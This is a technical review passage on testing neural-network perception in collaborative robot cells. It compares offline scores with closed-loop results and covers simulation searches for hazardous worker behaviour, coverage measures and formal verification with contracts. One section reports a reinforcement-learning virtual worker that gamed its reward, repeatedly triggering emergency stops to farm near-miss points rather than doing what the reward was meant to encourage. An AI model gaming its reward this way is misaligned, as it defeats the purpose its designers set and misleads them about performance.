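The method explains a known failure well, but it does less to show that offline testing is useful. It needs the images from just before a failure, which exist only after somebody has run the network in the loop and watched it fail, so a tester who has only recordings can't use it to find a failure. DAgger's better bound has the same limitation because it also needs data from the running policy.

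Some improvement is possible without running the network first. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering networks and ran each on 25 routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They wanted to know whether the offline error shows which network drives best, whereas Ul Haq and colleagues looked for the scenarios in which a given network fails.

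The squared steering error, measured on forward-facing camera images from an expert's drives, had a correlation of only 0.39 in magnitude with the share of routes completed, where 1 would be perfect. The offline error therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation in driving success. Two of the networks had the same squared error, 0.0066, in a town that neither had seen in training, but one completed 1 of the 25 routes and the other completed 14.

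The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included drives with deliberate steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when they included cameras pointing 30° to the left and right. Such images show the road as it looks from a car that has gone off course, so they test whether the network can steer back on course. Testers can collect them before letting a network drive.

Changing the error measure also helped. On the original forward-facing images, the correlation was 0.61 for absolute error and 0.64 for a count of the steps in which the error was large relative to the correct angle. The count identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons between network designs, compared with 6 of 12 for squared error.

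These correlations cover only the half of the networks with better offline scores, and narrowing the range this way usually weakens a correlation. But developers choose among their better networks, so this is the relevant range.

Codevilla and colleagues found that summing a network's errors over successive images correlated no better with its driving than averaging them. The usual explanation for the gap between offline and closed-loop results is that errors accumulate, in which case the sum should predict driving much better. A likely reason it didn't is that summing errors on a recording leaves out the feedback. The next recorded image is always taken from the expert's path, whatever the network predicted, whereas a car steered by the network drifts a little further off and sees a slightly less familiar view.

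The robot-arm results of Huang and colleagues fit this pattern. In both fields, the average error on an expert's recordings is a poor predictor of performance in the loop, and testing on better-chosen images or moments partly corrects this. For the conveyor cell, the equivalent of the side cameras would be photographs taken with the arm deliberately out of place, half covering the operator's hand or casting a shadow over it.

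### Acceptable predictions, failed tasks

A system can fail even when its neural network is accurate on every image it receives. Humeniuk and Reid (2024), in *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators*, studied this in two industrial tasks. In both, a simulated Kinova Link 6, an arm sold for collaborative use, moves three cardboard boxes from a conveyor belt to a pallet. The arm has a suction gripper in one task and a gripper with two parallel fingers in the other. A camera above the belt takes a picture, the network finds the centre and angle of each box, and the arm picks up the box detected with the highest confidence.

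The developers trained a separate network for each task on 960 simulated images and checked it on another 240. In this offline check, both networks reached a mean average precision of 0.98 out of 1, a standard score that depends on how well the detected outlines overlap the true ones.

The closed-loop tests varied ten parameters, which were the position and angle of each box and the brightness of the light. Half of the tests used random values, and the other half used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the scenes with the largest prediction errors, recombines and alters them, and tests the results. A test failed if a box ended up more than 5° out of line or more than half its own size away from its target. With the suction gripper, 1,326 of 2,175 tests failed (61%), and with the parallel gripper, 61 of 2,184 failed (3%).

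These percentages are not failure rates for normal work, since half of the tests came from a search for failures. But the contrast is nearly the same in the random tests alone, where 49% failed with the suction gripper and 2.5% with the parallel one. The test images may account for part of the gap between the offline score and the suction gripper's failure rate. They contained boxes turned by up to 25°, while the closed-loop tests allowed up to 30°. With evenly distributed angles, about 42% of the random scenes would contain at least one box at an angle outside the original range. A wider image set might have exposed that weakness offline. The difference in angles cannot explain the whole gap, because the parallel gripper had the same ranges and rarely failed.

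The researchers also recorded whether the network's predictions in each test were acceptable, meaning within 1 cm of the true centre and 5° of the true angle. The table combines this with the task outcome and leaves out nine tests that are not classified in the published counts.

| Prediction and outcome | Suction gripper | Parallel gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable prediction, task completed | 774 | 1,973 |
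| Poor prediction, task completed | 71 | 145 |
| Poor prediction, task failed | 1,292 | 21 |
| Acceptable prediction, task failed | 34 | 40 |

The last row contains the best evidence for testing the whole system. In these 74 tests, the robot failed its task even though a tester who checked the network's output for the same images would have passed it. Such cases make up two thirds of all failures with the parallel gripper. The search may have missed others, because the genetic algorithm looked for bad predictions rather than failed tasks. With the suction gripper, random testing found 22 such failures and the algorithm found only 12.

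These problems came from other parts of the robot. The arm sometimes shook just before it put a box down, which the engineers traced to how the controller calculates joint movements near certain arm positions. The open fingers of the parallel gripper could also hit a neighbouring box, or not fit between two boxes close together.

The network's errors still contributed to the failures, however. Humeniuk and Reid trained both networks further on the failed scenes and some near-failures, then ran those scenes again. Only 4 of about 1,600 still failed, so most failures with an acceptable prediction had disappeared as well. The tolerances partly explain this, because a prediction that is 4° off counts as acceptable but leaves the arm only 1° of error before the box is more than 5° out of line. An engineer could have found this problem on paper by dividing the permitted error between the network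 and the arm, but how much the arm needs is harder to know without running it. Because the networks had just trained on the same scenes, the rerun does not show how they would perform on new ones.

The second row shows that 145 of the 166 parallel-gripper tests with a poor prediction still ended well. In the steering experiments, by contrast, a poor offline result almost always meant a violation. Offline testing can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, depending on how much error the rest of the system tolerates.

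### From cars and boxes to a person at the belt

The steering results apply most directly to learned control policies, where each action changes the position from which the robot takes the next one. They apply less directly to a hand detector inside a braking function. The detector does not steer the arm off course, and once it detects the hand again, the controller can brake as usual if there is still time. Its offline and closed-loop results may therefore disagree in more or fewer scenarios than the 45% to 63% found for steering.

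The box-handling experiment is closer in hardware but contains very little feedback. For each pick, the arm returns to its starting position, the camera takes one picture, and the robot completes the whole pick from that picture. The experiment therefore mainly shows what happens when a network is combined with a real controller and gripper, and hardly tests whether the network's mistakes make its next images worse. A comparable failure in the conveyor cell would be the arm braking too slowly, or the software miscalculating the distance, after the detector has found the hand correctly. Such faults can occur in any collaborative application, with or without a learned component, and a test of the detector alone would miss them.

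The measures of harm also differ. The driving score was the distance from the centre of the lane, even though the simulated roads could include pedestrians. For the arm, a failure was a badly placed box. Task success can also be a poor substitute for safety in closed-loop tests. Among the driving networks of Codevilla and colleagues, how far a car got towards its destination had a correlation of only 0.44 with how far it drove between infractions, such as collisions. A trial in which a collaborative robot reliably finishes its work may therefore reveal little about how close it came to the operator.

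A person in the loop could make the results better or worse. An alert operator who pulls a hand back prevents some detection errors from causing harm, so a closed-loop test with careful volunteers could make a bad detector look good. But an operator who has learned to trust the arm may stop watching it, which would make the same errors more dangerous than they appeared on the test images. Of the work described so far, Patel and Chernova's simulated household comes closest to testing this, but its score measured helpfulness, not injury.

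A network that predicts the operator's movements can also have a low average error offline and still miss every reach towards the arm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hand rests for 95% of the time and reaches towards the arm for the other 5%. A network that always predicts that the hand will stay still has no error during the rests and is 40 cm off during the reaches, so its average error is 2 cm. This is a better average than that of a network that is always 3 cm off, but the first network gives the arm no warning of any reach. Scoring the reaches separately would reveal this without a closed-loop test. However, the recordings cannot show whether an arm that slows down early makes the operator hesitate or reach further, because the people recorded faced a different robot or none at all.

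On balance, the experiments show that a system can behave dangerously even when its network scores well offline, and that this is common in at least one well-studied setting. An offline score alone is therefore not sufficient evidence for a safety function. The experiments do not provide a number that an engineer could use for the detector in the conveyor cell.

### What offline testing does well

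The biggest advantage of offline testing is speed. In the Danish Technological Institute's laptop-refurbishment project, a UR10e collaborative robot unscrews and replaces laptop screens. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of the network that finds the screws in *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*. They added small patches of slightly altered colour to photographs and searched for the faintest patch that would cause the network to make a mistake. The search produced about 661,600 images. A simulated pick-and-place test with the suction gripper took 280 s, so the same number of closed-loop tests would keep one computer busy for almost six years.

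The search found patches that caused errors in 10% to 26% of its attempts, depending on the network, compared with 1.5% to 10% for random patches. In two of the three networks, most errors were wrong labels, such as mistaking a screw for an empty hole, and the networks rarely missed an object completely. Separating these kinds of error would be essential for a hand detector, because a missed hand is usually far more dangerous than a false alarm.

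The study describes how robust the screw detectors are and provides no evidence on whether the robot is safe to stand next to, though work on collaborative robots is easily misread that way. The institute designs the robot to work alongside people, but neither the robot nor a person took part in the tests. Isaku and colleagues are concerned with damage to laptops, and they did not measure how many detection errors would have caused any.

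Offline tests also find defects before there is a robot or simulator to run the network in. In the steering experiments, a large offline error nearly always indicated a real problem, so a developer could have sent the network back for more training without running simulated drives, which took half an hour each. A large error is a less clear sign of a problem in a system that tolerates errors, such as the parallel gripper, where a strict offline limit would reject many harmless predictions. For a safety function, though, rejecting harmless predictions is usually better than accepting harmful ones.

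Offline tests are also useful after a closed-loop test has found a failure. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages between the parts of a self-driving system during complete simulated drives. They used these messages to rebuild the inputs to the planning module, which decides where the car should go, and ran the module on its own. The isolated module reproduced all 658 collision failures from the full simulations, gave the same result every time, and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%.

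A developer of the hand detector could do the same with every near miss from a simulated cell, and keep the image sequences as a permanent test set. But these sequences show what happened while the old detector was controlling the arm's speed. A new version that finds the hand one image earlier would slow the arm sooner, and from that moment the recording no longer matches what the camera would see. If the new version passes the old sequences, it has corrected those errors, but the developer has to run the simulation again to check that the near miss is gone.

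## Simulation that searches for dangerous human behaviour

Finding a new near miss in simulation is harder than rerunning a known one, because the developer does not know in advance which operator actions will cause it. If the simulated operator follows the work instructions at a steady pace, the robot cell may run for months of simulated time without an incident, even though a real operator who forgets a step could be injured on the first day. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* therefore treats closed-loop testing as a way to generate situations that might violate the requirements.

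Falsification is an automatic search for conditions under which a system breaks a stated safety requirement. Developers of falsification tools compare them every year on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP 2024* (Khandait et al., 2024) describes the requirement as a logical formula with time limits, and the tool searches for starting conditions and inputs that violate it. For the conveyor cell, a requirement might be that the arm stands still within 0.4 s of a hand crossing a line on the belt, and the most important input is what the person does.

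### A worker as a list of actions

*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) applies this idea to a simulated workplace with a robot arm, a driverless transport vehicle and a worker. The worker walks to a storage table, picks up a part, waits for the vehicle to pass, walks back, puts the part down in front of the arm and waits again. A sensor mat registers the worker's return, and the arm then moves towards the part to process it. The model has deliberate safety flaws, so both the arm and the vehicle can hit a worker who departs from this routine.

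The simulated worker's behaviour has two parts. An action sequence lists the worker's actions in order, and movement parameters specify how the worker carries them out. Here the parameters are the walking speed and the two coordinates of the spot where the part ends up. With four possible actions and six places in the sequence, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. If each of the three parameters can take five values, every sequence has 125 versions, which makes 512,000 behaviours. That is far too many to simulate, so the method narrows them down in three steps.

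The search first excludes impossible sequences. A small model of the workflow tracks where the worker and the part are, and rejects any sequence in which the worker puts down a part without holding one. This leaves only 266 of the 4,096 sequences, but each has 125 versions, so 33,250 behaviours remain.

The method then ranks these sequences by their distance from the normal workflow, which is the smallest number of basic errors needed to turn one into the other. A basic error is adding, omitting or replacing an action, or swapping two neighbouring actions. For example, waiting before putting the part down, instead of afterwards, counts as one error. The search tries the closest sequences first, on the assumption that people make one or two errors more often than five.

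Finally, a risk score directs the search towards dangerous behaviour. It depends on the robot's speed v, the distance d between robot and person in metres, and, if they touch, the contact force F compared with the limit F_max for that part of the body:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v < v_{\text{crit}} \\ e^{-d} & \text{if } v \ge v_{\text{crit}} \text{ and } d > 0 \\ 1 + F/F_{\max} & \text{if } v \ge v_{\text{crit}} \text{ and } d = 0 \end{cases}$$

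A typical critical speed is 0.25 m/s. Suppose the arm moves at 0.5 m/s. If a hand is 0.4 m away, the risk is e^(−0.4), or 0.67. If the arm then hits the hand with 112 N and the permitted force is 140 N, the risk is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Huck and colleagues counted any risk above 1.7 as unsafe, which means any contact with more than 70% of the permitted force, so this collision would count as unsafe.

A simulation's score is the highest risk at any moment in it. The search can therefore rank simulations before it has found any collision. For example, a simulation in which the arm passes 0.4 m from the hand scores higher than one in which it passes at 1 m, which scores 0.37. The program first simulates the sequences with normal movements. For those with the highest scores, it then adjusts the walking speed and the position of the part, up to eight times per sequence, to raise the risk.

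The score ignores slow contact, however. An arm that pins a hand against the table at 0.2 m/s gets a risk score of zero, although ISO/TS 15066 also sets limits for clamping. To cover clamping, a developer has to lower the critical speed or add a case to the formula.

### How much the guidance helps

Huck and colleagues compared two versions of the guided search against choosing the sequence and parameters at random. The table gives the average number of hazardous behaviours each method found over ten attempts.

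| Search | 300 simulations | 500 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 26.7 |
| Guided, highest risk first | 16.9 | 34.0 |
| Guided, drawn in proportion to risk | 11.9 | 23.7 |

With 500 simulations, trying the highest-risk sequences first clearly found more hazards than random search. Its worst run found 30, while the best random run found 29. With 300 simulations, it found no more hazards than random search because the program could try only 180 of the 266 sequences before it moved on to adjusting movements. But the hazards it found were closer to the normal workflow, with an average of 2.6 errors instead of 3.0. Drawing sequences in proportion to their risk did worse than random search with both 300 and 500 simulations because it used many of them on sequences that were unlikely to become dangerous.

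The random search also drew only from the 266 possible sequences, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of the first step, which is probably the largest benefit. Without that step, more than nine in ten random draws would have been sequences that nobody could carry out.

Huck continued this work in his doctoral thesis, *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (2024). The first experiments use six simulated robot cells, each with a different planted flaw, such as a gap in the safety fence or a laser scanner field that is too small. The guided search builds a tree of possible movements and runs more simulations on the branches with the highest risk so far. With 320 simulations per attempt, random search missed the planted hazard in 7 of 60 attempts and guided search missed it in 1.

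That one miss happened in a cell with a sensor mat in front of the robot but nothing at the sides. On the left, a worker could walk round the mat and be hit with dangerous force. On the right, the worker could reach only the slow part of the arm near its base, where the force stayed below the limit. The search found the harmless contact on the right, which scored higher than any near miss, and kept trying variations of it until no simulations were left.

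Guided search can also do worse than random search. In a simulated gearbox assembly cell, modelled on one in a German car factory, it found fewer hazardous sequences when there were no safeguards. Huck then added a light curtain, a set of beams that stops the robot when somebody interrupts them, and shortened its response time step by step. The faster the curtain responded, the greater the advantage of guided search. When almost any mistake by the worker leads to a collision, random search finds many different collisions, whereas guided search keeps returning to the worst ones. Guided search is more useful in a well-protected cell, where developers also have the most trouble finding the remaining flaws by reasoning alone.

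### A detailed model or a complete search

A more realistic virtual worker makes a complete search harder. In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020), the worker combines one of five walking movements with one of six upper-body positions, which gives 30 possible actions. Each action lasts 0.2 s and a simulation contains eight of them, so there are 30⁸, or about 656 billion, possible sequences of 1.6 s. Simulating them all at one per second would take more than 20,000 years.

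The opposite approach is to use a model simple enough for a computer to check every possibility. The model might record only whether the worker is in the shared area and whether the robot is active, leaving out distances, forces and exact times. The search is then complete for the model, but not necessarily for the real workplace.

Huck combines the two in a two-level method. A simple model of the worker, the robot and the safety requirement first picks out every action sequence that could put the worker in the robot's area while it is moving. The detailed simulation then runs only these sequences, with different walking speeds and hand positions. In one cell this reduced 17,441 possible sequences to 22. In all three cells he tried, the two-level method found more hazardous sequences than random or guided search did with the same number of simulations.

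The two models' results differ for the gearbox cell. The last column counts sequences that the simple model had ruled out but the other searches found hazardous.

| Gearbox cell | Flagged by the simple model | Confirmed in simulation | Not confirmed | Ruled out but hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No light curtain | 83 | 45 | 38 | 11 |
| Slow light curtain | 83 | 13 | 70 | 0 |

The unconfirmed sequences only waste computing time. There are many of them in the cell with the curtain because the simple model has no clock and so can't rule out that the robot may stop too late. The 11 sequences in the last column matter much more, because a developer who relied on the two-level method would never have simulated them. They make up a fifth of the 56 sequences that turned out to be hazardous without a light curtain.

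The simple model missed a hazard in which the worker reached for a part and accidentally pressed the robot's start button with an elbow. The model could not represent this because it treated pressing the button as a separate, deliberate action. The detailed simulation included the positions of the elbow and the button, so the accidental press occurred even though nobody had thought of it.

Huck notes that a suitable simple model is hard to write when a component whose behaviour nobody fully understands, such as a neural network, influences the robot. This would affect the conveyor cell, where the model needs some rule for when the detector finds a hand. If an engineer cautiously assumed that the detector may miss any hand at any moment, the model would flag nearly every sequence in which the operator comes near the arm, and the first level would hardly narrow the search. For such systems,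 Huck suggests searching only in the detailed simulation.

### Choosing what to reward

The results of a guided search depend on how the developer defines risk. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, found this when testing a driverless vehicle that carries parts through a factory. Ceiling cameras track the workers, a controller predicts where they will walk and steers round them, and laser scanners stop the vehicle if that fails. The team connected the vehicle's real control software to a simulated factory and controlled a virtual worker by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

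The search exposed a real design flaw, a gap between the areas the vehicle's scanners cover. The virtual worker waited for the vehicle to pass and then stepped into the gap. In most settings, this kind of search also found more collisions than random walking did.

But in the first version the virtual worker often avoided collisions. It stepped in front of the vehicle, triggered an emergency stop, moved aside until the vehicle started again, and repeated this until time ran out. The reward encouraged this behaviour because a collision earned between 100 and 200 points but ended the simulation, while a near miss earned up to 1 point at every time step for up to 30 s. For example, at 20 steps a second, a worker who spent half of the 30 s at a distance of 0.5 m from the moving vehicle would collect about 180 points without touching it, if later points count as much as earlier ones.

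Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a program earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. The team solved it by rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each simulation. Average computing time also fell by 19% to 61%, depending on the setting. The 2021 arm experiments already scored each simulation by its highest risk, so they avoided this incentive.

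### Many failures of the same kind

Many of the collisions that a search finds may come from the same flaw. In the vehicle study, Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into nine types by features such as direction, speed and whether the scanner had triggered. Across the six settings with a scanner, the improved search found 38 of the 54 combinations of setting and type, and random walking found 35. The improved search therefore found more collisions, but they were only slightly more varied. Neither search found all nine types in any of these settings, although some types may not have been possible there.

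*Risk-driven Online Testing and Test Case Diversity Analysis for ML-enabled Critical Systems* (Adigun, Huck and colleagues, 2023) focuses on variety among test cases, using a simulated collaborative robot system that contains a learned component. The method searches for violations of safety requirements, groups the failures by similarity, and uses interpretable machine learning to describe the groups. These descriptions can also help turn failures into design rules. The replication package contains results for four search methods abbreviated ES, GA, SA and RS, which presumably stand for evolution strategy, genetic algorithm, simulated annealing and random search.

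Searching by risk was effective, but the researchers concluded that choosing a search method only by how many failures it finds can be misleading. Suppose one method finds 400 failures, all with the operator reaching from the left in dim light, and another finds 60 failures with five different causes. A better lamp might remove all 400, but the developer would learn about four further problems from the 60. The ranking of methods comes from one simulated case, so a developer with a different cell should compare them again.

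How failures are grouped depends on which features the tester records. If the tester doesn't record the colour of the operator's gloves, failures caused by grey gloves and failures caused by shadow may end up in the same group. The developer might then fix the lighting and believe both problems are gone.

### Measuring what the tests have covered

Coverage-based testing measures how many items on a predefined list the tests have covered. In software, these items are often the lines or branches of the program. Huck and colleagues report that Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder applied this approach to human-robot collaboration, using reinforcement learning to create tests that exercise as much of the control code as possible. Such tests can expose faults in rarely used parts of a controller, but they reveal little about a neural network, which usually runs the same code whether or not it detects a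 person's hand.

Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, measure coverage of situations instead. Their example is a cell in which an arm carries small metal parts between a workbench and a spot welder. A safety analysis first identifies hazards, such as a collision, and unsafe actions that could lead to them, such as the arm moving while something blocks its path. Each of these consists of simple conditions that are either true or false at a given moment. Coverage is then the share of all combinations of conditions that occurred in at least one test. For groups of N conditions out of a total of n, it is

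$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{combinations observed}}{2^N \times \binom{n}{N}}$$

Six true-or-false conditions, for example, form 15 pairs with four combinations each, or 60 combinations in total. If the tests produced 45 of them, coverage is 75%, and the tester can look up the 15 missing combinations. One might be that the arm is moving fast while a person is close. Either the safeguards make this combination impossible, or the tests didn't explore situations close to it.

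Lesage and Alexander also used their measures to guide the choice of tests, but this worked no better than choosing at random. The measures did help them narrow down the configurations and identify safety gaps. The setting was less demanding than Huck's because the virtual operator stayed in one place throughout each simulation.

Coverage is a useful addition to falsification because a list of failures doesn't show what the search left out. But the coverage percentage includes only conditions that somebody has already named. If the safety analysis didn't mention buttons, a test campaign could reach 100% coverage without simulating an elbow touching the start button.

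### What an empty search is worth

A hazard found in simulation is strong evidence that a robot cell is unsafe, provided the simulation is accurate. The developer can replay the sequence, see which safeguard failed, change it and search again. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Huck and colleagues state that their method can only find violations and cannot guarantee safety.

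If 500 random simulations contain no hazard, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.6% of the behaviours that the program generates are hazardous. This bound does not apply to real operators, because they do not choose their behaviour by drawing random numbers. A guided search does not allow this calculation, because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones.

The planted flaws also help in judging a search that finds nothing, because they show how often a search misses a hazard that is present. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 10% chance that the cell contains a hazard the simulation can show, a 10% chance that it contains one the simulation cannot show, and an 80% chance that it contains neither. If the search misses hazards the simulation can show in 1 of 60 attempts, as in Huck's six cells, finding nothing reduces the probability of such a hazard from 10% to about 0.2%.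 The probability of a hazard the simulation cannot show rises slightly, to 11%, because the search would have found nothing whether or not that hazard was present. Most of the remaining doubt is then about what the simulation cannot show, and more searches would not reduce it.

The miss rate of 1 in 60 is also optimistic. It comes from only six flaws, which Huck planted in models he knew could show them. In the cell with the sensor mat, the rate was 1 in 10. The simulations ran for at most eight to twelve actions, so they could not contain a hazard that takes longer to develop, for example when an operator gradually stops watching the arm over a shift.

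### Whether the virtual operator is realistic

All these searches depend on a human model, which represents the operator's actions and movements in the simulation. The models were simple. In the 2021 study, the worker could not stray from the planned walking path, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. In the 2020 study, the worker had no separate arm movements, so the program assumed contact whenever the robot came within reach and therefore overestimated how often the two touched. Walking speed was capped at 1.6 m/s in that study and 1.5 m/s in the vehicle study, so neither search covered running.

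More fundamentally, the worker in the 2021 study does not react to the robot. The program fixes the worker's actions and parameters before the simulation starts, so the worker carries on even if the arm is swinging towards them. The virtual worker in the vehicle study does respond to the vehicle, but moves so as to get hit. Neither behaves like an operator who notices a moving arm and pulls back, or who has learned to trust the robot.

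A worst-case search can answer this objection because it requires only a list of what people are able to do, not a prediction of how they will respond to the robot. If the list is rich enough, the search could try any sequence of actions an operator might take in response. The simulation produces the images that result from the detector's own mistakes, so nobody has to guess them in advance.

The search does not estimate how likely the dangerous behaviour is. Huck and colleagues adapted their method from an earlier one that also rewarded likely actions, but they removed this reward because they wanted to find hazards regardless of probability. In his thesis, Huck adds that good estimates of how people behave need large amounts of data and would be valid only for the task in which the data were collected. The number of errors that separate a sequence from the normal workflow is a rough substitute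 for its probability. Before accepting the residual risk, someone still has to judge how often a sequence with three errors, for example, will happen.

Huck proposes more detailed body models based on motion capture, which records how real people move. These models would make reaching and bending more realistic and might reveal collisions that a stiff figure cannot produce. They would not determine which actions belong on the list, and people may move differently beside different robots, so trials are still needed to find out how real people respond.

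### From the simulation to the real cell

*Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* describes risk management for robots with learned components as immature, and most experiments in this field leave out the hardest part, the learned components themselves. Huck's robot cells rely on laser scanners, mats and light curtains, which a simulator can imitate with simple geometry. In the vehicle study, the controller received the worker's position directly from the simulator and did not have to interpret camera images. These results show that a search can find dangerous human behaviour, but they provide little evidence about dangerous mistakes by a neural network.

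To test the hand detector in the conveyor cell, the simulator has to produce images, and the search has to vary the lighting and glove colour as well as the operator's movements. Because simulated images differ from real ones, the detector may fail on a simulated glove that it would recognise in a photograph, or recognise a simulated hand that it would miss in the factory. Stocco and colleagues had a similar concern about simulated roads.

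A developer can measure part of this gap offline by photographing hands in several hundred positions in the real cell, recreating each scene in the simulator, and running the detector on both sets of images. The developer needs to compare which hands the detector misses as well as how many. If it misses 20 of 1,000 hands in each set but only 5 of them are the same, the simulator has the right error rate but puts most of the errors in the wrong places, so a search in it would lead the developer to the wrong situations.

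A digital twin, a simulation built to match one particular installation, can reduce other differences between simulation and reality. The components of the twin that Lesage and Alexander used exchange messages much as they do on the real equipment. But the twin left out the handover of parts between operator and robot, which is the reason the two share a bench. Lesage and Alexander state that a safety case has to show that the simulated environment represents the real one.

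The most direct check is to repeat simulated situations in the physical cell, with a dummy or a test device in place of the person. In this way, falsification could supply the COVR protocol with hazardous situations that nobody had thought of. Huck's experiments were all simulated, so they do not show how many of the collisions would also happen in a real cell.

Repeating only the hazards that the search found in the real cell would reveal false alarms but not hazards missing from the simulation. To find those, the developer also has to run situations that were safe in simulation and compare the measured distances and stopping times with the predicted ones. If the arm stops 0.1 s later than in the simulation, the worker and the arm can end up 0.26 m closer together than predicted, at the speeds assumed for the protective separation distance. Any simulated near miss with a gap smaller than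 0.26 m could then be a real collision, and the developer would have to correct the model and run the search again.

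## Formal verification of the robot, its perception and the person together

A search in simulation tries some of the things that can happen in a robot cell, whereas a formal proof covers everything that can happen in a model of the cell. To get such a proof, an engineer models each part of the loop (the arm, the controller, the camera with its network, and the person) and states a property that must always hold. A program called a model checker then checks every state that the combined model can reach. If a state violates the property, the program prints the sequence of events that led there. Otherwise, the property holds for the model.

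A small invented model of the conveyor cell shows how this works. Time advances in steps of 0.1 s, with one camera image per step. A hand needs at least 0.5 s to get from a line on the belt to the arm. The arm comes to a stop 0.4 s after the detector reports a hand and stays still until the operator restarts it. The property to verify is that the arm never moves while a hand is within its reach.

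With a perfect detector, the model checker finds no violation. If the detector may miss one image, the arm stops after 0.5 s, just in time. If it may miss two, the model checker returns a counterexample in which the hand arrives 0.1 s before the arm has stopped.

### Proofs made for collaborative applications

Askarpour, Vicentini and colleagues developed SAFER-HRC, a method that uses formal verification to analyse the safety of human-robot collaboration. In 2017 the same group published a follow-up paper on modelling the operator's behaviour in such an analysis.

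The operator's behaviour needs this attention because an exhaustive check covers only the actions included in the model, as with Huck's simple model of the gearbox cell. Suppose the conveyor model assumes that the operator always clears the belt before restarting the arm. If the engineer drops this assumption, the operator may press the restart button with one hand while the other is still under the gripper, hidden from the camera. The model checker then finds a collision even if the detector never misses a visible hand.

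Gleirscher, Calinescu and their colleagues use formal models to generate a safety controller instead of checking one written by an engineer. The controller is software that triggers protective actions such as an emergency stop. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020), a tool called YAP turns a structured description of the risks into a Markov decision process, a model in which some steps are choices and others happen with given probabilities. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then searches for choices that keep risk and severity below set bounds. The method can handle several risks, countermeasures and safety modes at once.

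A controller generated in this way is "correct by construction" only within the model. Engineers still have to translate it into executable code and, according to the 2020 paper, verify the translation. *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) covers the synthesis, verification and testing of the control software together. *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) describes an ICONSYS iAM-R, a mobile robot that carries out a machining process alongside an operator in a prototype manufacturing cell.

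A model of this type can treat the operator in three ways, which lead to very different guarantees. If the program may choose the operator's actions as well as the controller's, it can settle on a controller that is safe only while the operator cooperates. If the operator's actions have fixed probabilities, the guarantee depends on whether those probabilities are right. The most cautious option assumes the operator takes the worst possible action at every step. This requires no probabilities, but the resulting controller may hardly ever let the arm move.

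Gleirscher and colleagues want controllers that are correct under explicit and preferably weak assumptions. In the 2020 paper, they list as future work allowing more varied decisions by the controller's environment, which they equate with weakening the assumptions behind the guarantee. In a shared cell, a safety controller's environment includes the operator.

### Verifying the network itself

The conveyor model assumed a limit on how many images the detector may miss. A proof about the real cell has to justify that number. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three approaches. An engineer can verify the network and model the sensor, specify a contract for the perception, or replace the camera and network with a probabilistic model estimated from data.

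Verifying the network means proving what it outputs for every input in some region. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, report such proofs for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units and five inputs, such as the distance and angle of the other aircraft. They grouped known inputs that have the same correct answer into regions and used a solver to check each region. They proved that the network never gives wrong advice in 125 regions and never gives one particular kind of wrong advice in another 52.

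This would be much harder for a hand detector. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million numbers instead of five, and Watson and colleagues say that network verification generally works only for networks of modest size. The proof would also need a mathematical description of how hands, gloves, light and lens produce an image. An engineer might prove that a small network still finds the hand in one stored photograph after slight changes to the pixels, but that proof would not cover the same hand in a different glove.

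### A contract between the detector and the rest of the cell

Contracts divide the proof into two parts. Păsăreanu and her colleagues explained the idea in 2018 with a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The first contract covers the brakes and the vehicle, and requires the car to stop within three seconds if the network outputs "red". The second requires the network to output "red" if the light is red. Together they imply that the car stops, and each can be checked with a tool suited to that part. But the network's contract covers only the sets of images for which a proof succeeded, so the car needs a fallback for all other images.

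In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), a program works out automatically what the network has to do. Let M₁ be the controller and the physical system, M₂ the camera and the network, P the safety property and A an assumption about the network's outputs. The rule behind the proof is

$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P\rangle}$$

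The upper left part means that the controller and physical system are safe whenever the assumption holds. The upper right part means that the camera and network always satisfy the assumption. If both are true, the complete system is safe, which is the statement below the line.

To find the assumption A, the program first checks whether the system is safe with perfect perception. If it isn't, the fault lies in the controller, and no network can correct it. The program then lets the network output anything, finds every sequence that ends in a violation, and works backwards from each violation to the last output that could have prevented it. Forbidding exactly those outputs gives the weakest possible assumption, so the system is safe if and only if the network satisfies it.

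In the conveyor model, M₁ contains the controller, the arm and the operator's movements. The arm can still stop in time if the detector misses a hand in one image, but not if it misses it in two. The weakest assumption is therefore that the detector never misses the hand in both of the first two images after the hand crosses the line.

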